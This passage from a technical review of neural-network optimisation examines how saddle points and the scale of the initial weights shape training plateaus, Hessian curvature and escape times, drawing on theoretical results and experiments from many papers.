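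Adam also makes the length of a plateau harder to interpret. On f = (x² − y²)/2, with y starting at 0.000001, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 increases y by 1% per step and needs almost 1,400 steps to reach 1. Adam in its simplest form, without averaging over past gradients, needs only 100 because it moves each weight by the full step size however small the gradient is. A saddle that hardly delays Adam could therefore delay gradient descent for much longer.

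The networks differed in the size of their initial output weights as well as in width, because the team used Glorot initialisation, which gives narrower networks larger output weights. With ten classes and m hidden neurons, the variance of these weights is 2/(m + 10), or 0.1 for 10 neurons and about 0.002 for 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the extra neurons from that of the smaller weights. The smallest sufficient width for these images is also unknown, so the narrow networks may not have been over-parameterised.

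### Slow training and the physics of glass

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, used the physics of glass to study slow training. They treated the loss as the energy of a physical system and compared training with sudden cooling. A suddenly cooled glass ages, meaning that it rearranges more slowly the longer it has been cold. To see whether networks also age, they measured how far the weights moved between step t_w and step t_w + t for many waiting times t_w.

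Researchers trained four networks with stochastic gradient descent, including one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and an 18-layer image network. In each network, the loss was flat at first and then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, while the weights aged, meaning that they changed more slowly the longer training had run. In the runs that lasted long enough, the loss approached zero, the ageing stopped, and noise kept the weights drifting along the bottom of the loss landscape.

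With only 10 hidden units, the single-layer network behaved more like a glass. On CIFAR-10 its loss levelled off above zero, and the movement of its weights suggested that it had become trapped in poor local minima. The team conjectured that a sharp transition separates a hard phase for under-parameterised networks from an easy phase for over-parameterised ones. They compared only networks with 10 and 10,000 units, so they could not locate the transition.

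They attributed the slowdown in the large networks to a growing number of flat directions, but they inferred this from the loss and the movement of the weights, which don't rule out saddles. In the model glass they used for comparison, motion slows because fewer directions lead downhill over time, much as on a path past saddles of decreasing index. The early flat stretch is also weak evidence of a plateau, because they plotted time on a logarithmic scale. A loss that decays exponentially with a time constant of 1,000 steps falls by less than 10% in the first 100 steps, but those steps take up two fifths of the axis in a run of 100,000.

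### Negative curvature without a saddle nearby

Other groups have measured the Hessian during training and found negative eigenvalues. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* explains where these come from by splitting the Hessian into two parts. If f is the network's output on one example and ℓ(f) the loss on that example, the Hessian is the average over all examples of

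ℓ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The first part never has negative eigenvalues because ℓ is convex, so negative curvature can come only from the second part. For squared error, the second part is the remaining error multiplied by the curvature of the output. Negative curvature therefore requires some remaining error, but it can occur away from critical points.

The two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how misleading negative curvature can be. Its only saddle is at the origin. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.101 the output is 1.01, so the error is 0.01, and the Hessian is

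| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.0102 | 1.02 |
| w₂ | 1.02 | 100 |

The determinant is about −0.02, so one eigenvalue is negative, at about −0.0002. But the saddle is 10 units away, while the nearest global minimum, at w₂ = 0.1, is 0.001 away. If the error were ten times smaller, the negative eigenvalue would be about ten times smaller too.

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K, the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, so any critical point must be at least the gradient norm divided by K away. In the example, the gradient norm is about 0.1 and K is about 100, so the minimum distance is about 0.001. This bound can rule out a nearby saddle but cannot prove that there is one.

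*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* also reports results for networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, trained on the same 1,000 MNIST images. After training, the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues was about the same at every width, so it does not reflect whatever shortens the plateau in wider networks.

Negative curvature is strongest at the start of training. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) estimated the whole Hessian spectrum for image networks, some with more than ten million weights. Large negative eigenvalues dominated before training, but in a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 they had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. The network may have started near a saddle and left it quickly, but falling errors alone would produce the same change.

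By contrast, at the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues of an 18-layer network added up to almost as much as the positive ones (0.434 and 0.449). Ghorbani and colleagues point out that networks can fit MNIST and CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but not ImageNet. Larger remaining errors would explain the difference even if there were no saddle nearby.

The directions of negative curvature also change quickly. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained an image network with 3.3 million weights on MNIST. They took the direction of most negative curvature at step 2,500 and measured the curvature along it at other times in training, when it was often positive. The directions with the most positive curvature stayed strongly curved. Near a strict saddle, the same downward-curving direction should persist while the path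 stays close, so a long stay at a single saddle is unlikely to explain this result.

Following a direction of negative curvature could still lower the loss. For each eigenvector, Alain and colleagues searched for the step that reduced the loss most, and the largest reductions were along directions of negative curvature. These possible reductions did not shrink during training, which suggests that the optimiser made poor use of them, but this does not necessarily mean that it was stuck.

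### Curvature in language models

Researchers have extended curvature measurements to much larger models, but much of this work tracks only the largest positive eigenvalue, which limits the usable step size. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks a proxy for this eigenvalue in language models with up to 7 billion weights, and *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes a way to estimate the eigenvalue while a large transformer trains. Neither the eigenvalue nor the proxy gives information about downhill directions.

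Cai and colleagues also measured negative curvature in language models with up to 787 million weights. They found it throughout training, at up to about a tenth of the size of the largest positive curvature. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the step size were at its stability limit, curvature that negative could make a displacement grow by about 20% per step, or more than tenfold in 13 steps. Training remained stable, so either the curvature along these directions changes before the weights have moved far, as in the MNIST network, or the weights move away from these directions. If negative curvature were a sign of a nearby saddle, these models would have been near one throughout training.

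*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues for an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. The measurement was made on the finished model, so it gives no information about the path that training took. It also used a small public collection of Wikipedia text, because OpenAI has not published the training data. The eigenvalues therefore describe the curvature of a different loss from the one used in training, and the paper calls the result only indicative.

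The strongest recent evidence that training passes near a saddle comes from a much smaller transformer, with about 600,000 weights. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained it on strings that each had K possible answers and a two-character code indicating the right one. At first the model gave all K answers equal probability regardless of the code, which produces a loss of ln K, or about 3 for K = 20. The loss stayed at that level for thousands of steps, and then the model learned to use the code quite suddenly.

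The gradient was small on the plateau. For K = 20, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, and the smallest became positive once the model had learned the task. Successive weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions until the loss began to fall, and then aligned. Sahasrabudhe interprets this as a random walk on a flat saddle that ends when the weights reach a downward path. Larger step sizes lengthened the plateau, from 2,100 training steps at 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002, which is hard to explain if the model had to cross a barrier.

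This combination of signs is more convincing than negative curvature alone, but most of the results come from a single random seed, and the reported curvature seems too weak to explain the escape. With plain gradient descent and the standard step size of 0.001, a displacement would grow by only 0.0005% per step and take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The model escaped far sooner, probably in part because it was trained with a version of Adam, which enlarges steps where gradients are small. If so, the raw eigenvalues are a poor guide to how fast the weights can escape.

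### The missing distance

None of these studies of language models and other transformers reports how far the weights were from a saddle. In theoretical work, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves that, for suitable starting weights, gradient flow comes within a chosen small distance of a line segment around a saddle. At that saddle, both neurons point in the same direction, halfway between their two targets.

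*Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (2026) defines the closest approach for a matrix model as the smallest value over the whole path of

‖M(t) − M₁‖ / ‖M₁‖,

where M(t) is the matrix that the model computes at time t and M₁ is its first non-zero stationary point. Dividing by the size of M₁ makes the distance independent of units. But this is a distance between outputs, which can be small even when the weights are far apart. The two-weight network computes zero both at the origin and at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0, yet only the origin is a saddle.

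For the students with 5 neurons, the distance in weights would be easy to calculate. One could find the critical points behind the symmetry-induced saddles by training narrower networks. Suppose that student neuron i, with incoming weights wᵢ, counts as a copy of neuron c(i) in the narrower network, whose incoming weights are w*. The squared distance to the resulting flat set of critical points is

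Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w*_c(i)‖² + Σⱼ (sⱼ − a*ⱼ)²/kⱼ,

where kⱼ is the number of copies of neuron j, sⱼ is the sum of their output weights, and a*ⱼ is the output weight of the original. A critical point with three neurons gives only 150 such sets in a network of five, so a computer could check them all at every training step. Comparing the smallest distance with the gradient norm would show whether a plateau coincides with a close pass.

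## How width and initial weight size set the distance to a saddle

Theory can sometimes rule out saddles near a training path without locating any. These results depend at least as much on the size of the initial weights as on the number of neurons.

### Why the lazy regime keeps training away from saddles

With squared error, the loss is never negative, and at a saddle it can still fall, so every saddle has a loss above zero. To rule out saddles near the path, it is therefore enough to show that every critical point there has zero loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) do this in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* with a lower bound on the gradient.

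Let e be the list of errors on the n training examples, so that L = ½‖e‖², and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's n outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, so

‖∇L‖² = eᵀJJᵀe ≥ λ‖e‖² = 2λL.

Here JJᵀ is the tangent kernel, an n × n matrix that describes how a small training step on one example changes the outputs on the others, and λ is its smallest eigenvalue. If λ is positive, small weight changes can adjust the outputs on all the examples independently, and the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero. With λ = 0.1 and a loss of 1, the gradient norm is at least √0.2, or about 0.45.

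The constant depends on how the loss is scaled. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, averages the squared errors over the n examples, which changes the factor from 2λ to 4λ/n. With 1,000 examples and the same λ and loss, the guaranteed gradient norm is only 0.02.

A wider version of the two-weight network has m hidden units and computes y = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)x. It is also trained to return 1 when x = 1, and its only saddle is again the origin. Because there is one training example, λ is a single number, the sum of the squares of all the weights. In this network, λ is therefore the squared distance to the saddle.

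The bound is generally useful only if λ is positive at the start and stays positive along the path. To show that the initial λ is positive, Liu and colleagues rely on 2018 proofs by Du and co-authors that λ is positive in infinitely wide networks unless the data are degenerate. If the same input appears twice, for example, two rows of J are equal and λ is zero. A wide finite network is very likely to start with a similar λ to an infinitely wide one. A network with fewer weights than examples has λ = 0 everywhere, so the bound does not help.

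To show that λ stays positive, Liu and colleagues limit how fast J can change. Suppose that within a distance R of the start, the second derivatives of each output never exceed h, and the size of J never exceeds G. Then λ falls by at most

2G√n · hR.

In wide networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer, h shrinks like 1/√m for any fixed R, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Making the network 100 times wider therefore reduces the bound on how far λ can fall over the same distance to about a tenth. If the network is wide enough, λ stays above some positive value μ throughout the ball of radius R, so the ball contains no saddles.

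The last step is to show that training stays inside the ball. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps reaches zero loss within a distance of 2G‖e₀‖/μ, where e₀ is the list of initial errors. This distance does not shrink to zero as the network widens because, although each weight moves only about 1/√m, there are many weights.

The proof can require very large widths. For a network with one hidden layer, the required width grows like R⁸, so doubling the radius R multiplies it by 256. For two hidden layers, it grows like R¹⁴. These widths are sufficient, and much narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theorem does not show this.

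Large initial weights can also keep λ positive, as width does in the lazy regime. Chatterjee proves that gradient descent reaches zero loss in networks of any fixed width if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. The proof also requires smooth, increasing activations and an unusual start, in which the first-layer weights are zero, the other hidden weights are positive, and the output weights are large. In the original two-weight network, one such start is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, which is 10 units from the saddle and about 0.1 from the nearest minimum. Gradient flow keeps w₂² − w₁² at 100, so the path never comes within 10 units of the saddle.

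### The distance theorem for deep linear networks

Jacot and colleagues worked out how far a random start is from the nearest saddle and from the nearest global minimum. Their theorem covers linear networks with D weight matrices and m units in every hidden layer. All weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance m^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. The theorem requires γ to be at least 1 − 1/D, because with larger weights the initial output would grow without limit as the network widens.

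The table shows how the two distances scale with width, leaving out constants.

| Initial weights | Nearest saddle | Nearest global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| γ < 1 | m^((1−γ)/2), grows with width | m^(−(1−γ)(D−1)/2), shrinks with width |
| γ = 1 | Constant | Constant |
| γ > 1 | m^(−(γ−1)/2), shrinks with width | Constant |

For networks with one hidden layer (D = 2), this gives the following distances, again without constants.

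| Width | Saddle, γ = 0.5 | Minimum, γ = 0.5 | Saddle, γ = 2 | Minimum, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Making the network a hundred times wider puts its starting point about three times as far from the nearest saddle if γ = 0.5, but a tenth as far if γ = 2. Whether a network starts near a saddle therefore depends on both its width and how the initial weights shrink as the width grows.

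The network with m hidden units has 2m weights with variance m^(−γ), so their squares add up to about 2m^(1−γ). The distance to the saddle is the square root of this sum, or about √2 · m^((1−γ)/2). The sum also equals λ. If λ is large, the output changes by √λ per unit of distance, so correcting an error of 1 requires moving only about 1/√λ. With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 hidden units, λ is about 200, the saddle is about 14 units away and the nearest minimum is about 0.07 away.

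In deeper networks, there is usually a saddle closer than the origin. Setting only the first and last weight matrices to zero produces a saddle, because every slope of the loss has at least one of these matrices as a factor. These two matrices have about m entries each, compared with m² for a matrix between two hidden layers, so setting them to zero takes a much shorter step than setting every matrix to zero. With three weight matrices and γ = 1.5, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 raises the distance to the origin from about 3.2 to 10 but reduces the distance to the nearest saddle from about 0.32 to 0.1.

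Jacot and colleagues also trained linear networks with four weight matrices at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, using ten random seeds for each. As the networks got wider, the plateaus in the loss disappeared with γ = 0.75 but became longer with γ = 1.5. The task and the step size were the same in both cases, so the opposite trends are good evidence that the scaling of the initial weights determines whether extra width removes the plateaus or lengthens them.

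The theorem applies only to linear networks and describes only the starting point of training. For γ < 1, it is reasonable to extend the conclusion to the whole path, since a minimum is very close and the saddles are far away. For γ > 1, training begins near a saddle, but the theorem does not show whether the path later passes near others.

### The borderline case

At γ = 1, adding width doesn't change how far the starting point is from saddles, so the constant in the variance becomes important. If the weights of the network with m hidden units have variance c/m, their squares add up to about 2c at any large width. The table gives the resulting distances.

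| c | Distance to the saddle | Distance to the nearest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.07 |

With c = 100 the start resembles the lazy regime, and with c = 0.01 the starting point is about nine times closer to the saddle than to a minimum. In this network, the path gets almost no closer to the saddle than it is at the start. As in the two-variable example, gradient flow grows the component of the weights with aᵢ = bᵢ and shrinks the component with aᵢ = −bᵢ. The path is closest to the saddle when the two components have equal length, which they nearly do at the start.

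For one hidden layer, γ = 1 is the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over m neurons with weights of ordinary size. (Dividing both weights of each neuron by √m has the same effect as dividing the sum by m.) For deeper networks, γ = 1 corresponds to the maximal-update scaling, which is designed to keep every layer learning as the width grows. Glorot initialisation, which Şimşek and colleagues used on MNIST, also approaches γ = 1 in networks with one hidden layer, because the variances of both sets of weights shrink like 1/m once m is much larger than the numbers of inputs and outputs.

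Jacot and colleagues describe this regime as harder to characterise than the other two. In their experiments with γ = 1, even the wide networks approached a saddle early in training, and the plateaus were about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100.

The best-known positive result is in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018), which studies networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many neurons. In this limit, training moves a distribution of neurons instead of a list of weights. The loss is convex in this distribution but not in the weights.

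Chizat and Bach conclude that if the initial neurons cover all directions and gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. At any other distribution of neurons, convexity implies that adding some kind of neuron would lower the loss. A continuous flow cannot open a gap in the initial coverage, so some neurons of that kind are still present. These neurons grow and move training away from that distribution. For finite networks, the loss approaches its lowest value as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order.

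The theorem assumes that training converges. It gives no estimate of the width or time required, so any particular finite network may still fail. It applies to sigmoid units under some technical conditions, but to ReLU units only after a change of variables that makes the output a smooth function of the weights. The theorem also doesn't rule out passing near saddles. Training may closely approach a bad stationary point before the growing neurons move it away.

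Chizat and Bach also trained ordinary ReLU networks on targets generated by a 4-neuron network. The run with 5 neurons failed, and those with 10 and 100 succeeded. These results are similar to those for the students with 5 and 45 neurons in the experiment by Şimşek and colleagues.

### Early alignment in wide ReLU networks

For ordinary ReLU units, the conclusion can fail at any width. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that gradient flow can end at a bad stationary point even in an infinitely wide network. They use the mean-field scaling with a small constant s, so each starting weight is s/√m times a random number of ordinary size. They also assume that each neuron's output weight is at least as large in magnitude as the length of its incoming weight vector.

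While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the errors hardly change. A neuron with incoming weights w and output weight a then approximately follows

dw/dt = aD,  da/dt = w·D,

where D is the average over the training set of each label times its input, counting only the examples on which the neuron is active. The neuron's direction turns at a rate that does not depend on s. Its size has to grow from a tiny value, which takes a time proportional to log(1/s). With a small enough s, most neurons therefore settle into one of a few directions before they have any noticeable effect on the output. This is early alignment.

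One of Boursier and Flammarion's experiments has three data points, with inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 and labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Two ReLU neurons with biases can fit these points exactly. But the neurons have only one direction to align with, and a neuron pointing that way is active on all three inputs. Such neurons are linear on the data, so together they can produce only a straight line. Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200,000 neurons with s = 0.001 for two million steps, and it ended on the least-squares line. The line's values at the three inputs are about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64, which leaves a loss of about 0.09, compared with 0.31 at the start.

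A neuron with a positive output weight, active only on the leftmost or the rightmost point, would reduce the loss further, but alignment has removed all such neurons. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight would increase the loss. Each row of J is now a linear function of two numbers, the input and the constant that multiplies the bias, so the three rows are linearly dependent and the tangent kernel's λ is zero, even at a width of 200,000.

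Despite its width, the network also started very close to a saddle, the origin. The squares of its initial weights add up to about 4s², so it started about 0.002 from the origin and ended about 1.1 from it.

This is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem, whose proof relies on the neurons continuing to cover all directions. That coverage can disappear because the data set is finite and the ReLU has a kink. Without the extra factor of 1/√m in the starting weights, the network would be in the lazy regime, where training does reach a global minimum.

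### Is the bad stationary point a saddle?

Boursier and Flammarion show that the answer depends on the starting weights. For each neuron with output weight a and incoming weights w, gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant. So if a starts out strictly larger in magnitude than the length of w, it can never reach zero. If this holds for every neuron, the end point is a local minimum.

If the two are exactly equal for a neuron, all of its weights can shrink to zero. The end point may then be a saddle, because some small change to that neuron would lower the loss. The run with 200,000 neurons used exactly equal sizes, so it may have ended at a saddle. This does not conflict with the theorem that almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle, because starting points with exactly equal sizes have zero volume. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss.

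The starting points that lead to the local minimum have positive volume at every finite width, but how often training begins at one depends on how the weights are drawn. Some schemes always satisfy the condition on the sizes. One such scheme gives every output weight the value ±s/√m and draws the incoming weights from a ball of radius s/√m. With independent Gaussian weights, one input and a bias, a single neuron satisfies the condition with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. The probability that ten neurons all satisfy it is about one in 200,000, and it falls further as the network widens.

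Without this condition, some output weights change sign early in training on the three-point data, the neurons continue to cover all directions, and the network reaches a global minimum. But ordinary Gaussian starts can fail on other data sets. Boursier and Flammarion also trained a very wide network from such a start on 40 points generated by a network with eight neurons. The trained network ended up equivalent to one with only five neurons and failed to learn two small bumps in the target. They do not determine whether this end point was a saddle or a local minimum.

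## How long training stays near a saddle

Training stays near a saddle longer when it starts closer to it, and how much longer depends on how flat the saddle is. As the starting distance shrinks, this time grows only logarithmically at a strict saddle, but it can grow as an inverse power of the distance at the saddle that deep networks have at zero weights.

### Waiting at a strict saddle

Let u be the displacement from a strict saddle along a direction in which the loss curves downwards with strength h. Close to the saddle, gradient flow obeys du/dt = hu, so u(t) = u₀e^(ht). Growing from u₀ to a size R therefore takes a time of

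(1/h) · log(R/u₀).

Gradient descent with step size α multiplies u by 1 + αh at each step, so the number of steps it needs is about 1/(αh) times the same logarithm. As in the two-variable example, curvature affects this number far more than the starting distance does.

Training from a random start rarely stays long near a single saddle of this kind. If u₀ is uniform between −1 and 1, the time u takes to reach size 1 exceeds T with probability e^(−hT). The average time is 1/h, and only about one run in 22,000 takes more than ten times that long.

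Training stays near a saddle for longer only if the unstable coordinate u shrinks first. Du and colleagues describe a long valley that leads to a saddle. Each step in the valley halves u, and each step near the saddle multiplies it by 1.5. After 100 steps in the valley, u is about 10³⁰ times smaller, but it returns to its original size in 171 steps near the saddle. Training therefore spends only 1.7 times as long near the saddle as in the valley.

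### How a chain of saddles compounds the delay

In the exponential-time example that Du and colleagues constructed, the path has to leave d saddles in turn, each along a different coordinate. While the path is near one saddle, the loss curves upwards along the coordinates it will need later, so those coordinates shrink, which brings the path closer to the next saddle.

Suppose the upward curvature is q times as strong as the downward curvature, and the path leaves the first saddle at time t₁. Until then, the second coordinate shrinks at q times the rate at which it will later grow, so it needs at least another qt₁ to recover. The path therefore leaves the second saddle no earlier than (1 + q)t₁, the third no earlier than (1 + q)²t₁, and so on. The proof uses q ≈ 2.72, so getting past ten saddles takes at least 3.72⁹, or about 136,000, times as long as getting past the first.

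This happens from ordinary starting points, drawn uniformly from a cube around the first saddle. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) argues that gradient descent can also take exponential time on functions of two variables, when its path enters an exponentially thin band around one axis.

Du and colleagues built their function from quadratic pieces joined by polynomials, and placed the saddles so that each one shrinks the coordinate that gradient descent needs to escape the next. The function does not resemble a network loss. They point out that gradient descent may do well on functions with special structure, and cite a matrix problem in which it stays away from all saddles. Linear networks with one hidden layer also lack this shrinking effect. If such a network learns two separate features with signal strengths 1 and 0.5, both growing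 from 0.001, the weights for the second feature grow while the first is still being learned. The features take 6.9 and 13.8 units of time, so the second wait depends on the second feature's own signal strength and is not lengthened by the first wait.

### What added noise changes

*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of gradient descent that occasionally adds noise. When the gradient is small and the method has not added noise recently, it moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position. In the chain of saddles, this resets the unstable coordinate to roughly the radius of the ball, so the method spends about as long near each saddle. In simulations by Du and colleagues with 5 and 10 dimensions, the plateaus stayed about equally long with noise, while under plain gradient descent each plateau was longer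 than the previous one by a fixed factor.

The method works in high dimensions because the points that stay stuck form a thin band. Near a quadratic saddle with a million weights, a random point in the ball has less than a one in a thousand chance of landing within a millionth of the ball's radius of the stable directions. From outside this band, the unstable coordinate grows to the ball's radius in a time of at most 13.8/h. Jin and colleagues proved that the total number of steps grows like log⁴(d)/ε², where d is the number of weights and ε is the accuracy. Going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies log⁴(d) by only 16.

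The known bound is worse with minibatch gradients. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of about 1/ε⁴ steps for stochastic gradient descent with added noise. Roy, Balasubramanian and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε² for models that can fit every training example in *Escaping Saddle-Points Faster under Interpolation-like Conditions* (2020). They assume that the average squared length of the minibatch gradient is at most ρ times the squared length of the full gradient, so the noise is small wherever the full gradient is small.

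A large ρ greatly weakens this assumption. In the earlier example of a saddle that traps single-example training, where xy is 1 for half the examples and −0.9 for the rest, ρ is 362 near the saddle. A formula derived by Roy and colleagues implies that a batch would need about 361 examples to reduce the variance of the gradient to the gradient's squared length.

These guarantees also allow some saddles as end points, because they only require a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρ′ε), where ρ′ limits how fast the Hessian changes. The non-strict saddle at the origin of the three-weight network meets these conditions for every ε, because its Hessian is zero.

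### The saddle at zero weights

Consider a linear network with one weight per layer. Suppose r of the weights start at the same small value u, while the others have a product κ of ordinary size. The output is κuʳx. If x has variance 1 and Γ is the average of xy, which measures how strongly the input and the target are correlated, then gradient flow on the small weights obeys

du/dt = κ(Γ − κuʳ)u^(r−1).

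The factor u^(r−1) arises because the slope with respect to one small weight is proportional to the product of the other r − 1. While u is small, the term κuʳ is negligible. Setting κ = 1 and treating the larger weights as fixed leaves

du/dt = Γu^(r−1).

With r = 1, the right-hand side is Γ even at u = 0, so there is no saddle and u grows at a constant speed. With r = 2 it is Γu, the equation for a strict saddle. With r of 3 or more the saddle is non-strict, and growing from ε to 1 takes

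(ε^(−(r−2)) − 1) / ((r − 2)Γ).

The table gives the times for Γ = 1.

| Small layers r | From 0.01 to 1 | From 0.001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 330,000 | 330 million |

At a strict saddle, every doubling of u takes the same time, 0.69 here. With four small layers, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 3,750 of the 5,000 units. The choice of end point therefore makes little difference, and stopping at ½ instead of 1 shortens the total time by less than two units. The neglected term also makes little difference, because it slows growth only once u is no longer small.

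### An escape law for smooth nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same exponents hold for fully connected networks with smooth activations. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1, the time to leave the saddle is of order

- 1/Γ for r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target times the input. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not on the total depth. Training stays near the saddle for a time of order log(1/ε) in a twenty-layer network with two small layers, and for a time of order 1/ε² in a four-layer network whose layers are all small.

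Total depth can still change the constant factor in the time spent near the saddle. In the one-weight-per-layer network this factor is 1/κ, so ten later layers that each halve the signal make that time about a thousand times longer. The theorem does not specify such constants, which may also depend on the width.

The proof has to show that the small layers grow together, as the equal weights do in the simple model. In linear networks, gradient flow keeps the difference between the sums of squared weights in adjacent layers constant. Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for how this difference changes when the activation σ is not linear. The change is driven by the quantity

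zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where z is the input to a unit. It is zero if σ is linear, and about −⅔z³ for tanh. At z = 0.01 that is less than a millionth, so the balance between the layers barely shifts during the escape. Near the saddle, the gradient of each layer also acts almost entirely along a single direction, set by E[yx]. The strength of the signal along that direction then follows the scalar equation up to constant factors.

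The theorem covers gradient flow on squared error in networks with a single output. The activation must be zero at zero and have a positive slope there, as tanh, GELU and SiLU do. The inputs must have mean zero and no heavy tails, and Γ must be positive. The most restrictive condition is that the initial output must be positively correlated with the linear part of the target. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses this correlation, so a symmetric random start meets the condition at most half the time.

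The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies deep ReLU networks with small initial weights. It analyses the "escape directions" out of the origin, which serve the same role as Hessian eigenvectors at a strict saddle.

### How well the law fits

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the simulations. For r = 4, they also compared tanh, GELU and SiLU activations. The predicted time changed by a factor of 38 between the smallest and largest starting scales, while the fitted constant changed by less than 10% for each activation. This is good support for the exponent, although the starting scales in that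 comparison differed only by a factor of five.

Tests also supported the predicted dependence on Γ. Because E[yx] is a vector, two features of the target can partly cancel. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, two equally strong features give a Γ about one-eighth as large when their directions are 170° apart as when they are at right angles, so training stays near the saddle about eight times as long. Across 18 test conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%.

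For MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the team calculated Γ directly from the training data. Using a constant fitted on one MNIST run, they predicted the escape times on both datasets, and the predictions also held under ordinary gradient descent and minibatch training. These results concern the first departure from the saddle, and the theory does not cover how the network later learns the nonlinear part of the target.

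### When depth outgrows width

Standard initialisation schemes choose the weight variance so that signals neither grow nor shrink on average from layer to layer. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, show that the average is misleading in networks that are much deeper than they are wide. In a linear network with D layers of width m and Gaussian weights, the squared size of the signal keeps a mean of 1, but its variance is

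(1 + 2/m)^D − 1.

With 128 layers, the variance is about 0.22 at width 1,280 and 2,300 at width 32. At width 32, rare draws with very large signals keep the mean at 1, while a typical draw is far smaller. For depth D and width m, the squared signal of a typical draw is roughly e^(−D/m), which is about 0.02 at width 32 and 0.9 at width 1,280. The collapse therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, and increasing width in proportion to depth is enough to prevent it.

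The gradient and the Hessian shrink along with the signal, so training starts on a plateau with weak curvature of both signs. Orvieto and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Stochastic gradient descent had difficulty leaving the plateau, but RMSprop, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, trained the network successfully. In experiments on linear networks of width one, gradient descent was faster with added noise but remained orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop at every noise level. Noise helps less here than in the chain of strict saddles because it moves the weights a little without making the surrounding region steeper.

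The extreme case is a deep linear network with one unit per layer. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on such a network, started from standard random weights, almost always needs a number of steps exponential in the depth. Unlike the chain of saddles, the loss here comes from an actual network, though a very simple one. Shamir's experiments with linear networks 25 units wide indicate that the number of steps can also grow exponentially with depth in wider networks.

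The formula for small layers shows where the exponential dependence on depth comes from. If all the weights start at 0.5, every layer counts as small and r is the total depth. With Γ = 1, the weights take about 32 units of time to grow to 1 in a network with 10 layers, and about 14,600 in one with 20. If they start at 0.9 instead, the 20-layer network takes only 0.3 units.

This plateau is not close to a saddle. When all 20 weights are 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is only about 0.000002, but a saddle of this network needs at least two weights equal to zero. The nearest saddle is therefore 0.71 away, about a third of the distance the weights still have to travel to reach 1.

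### How much extra neurons help at a flat start

The escape law excludes targets with Γ = 0. *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies one such target, the square of the input's component along a hidden direction. The student network has p neurons that square their inputs, their weight vectors have fixed length, and training uses each random example once.

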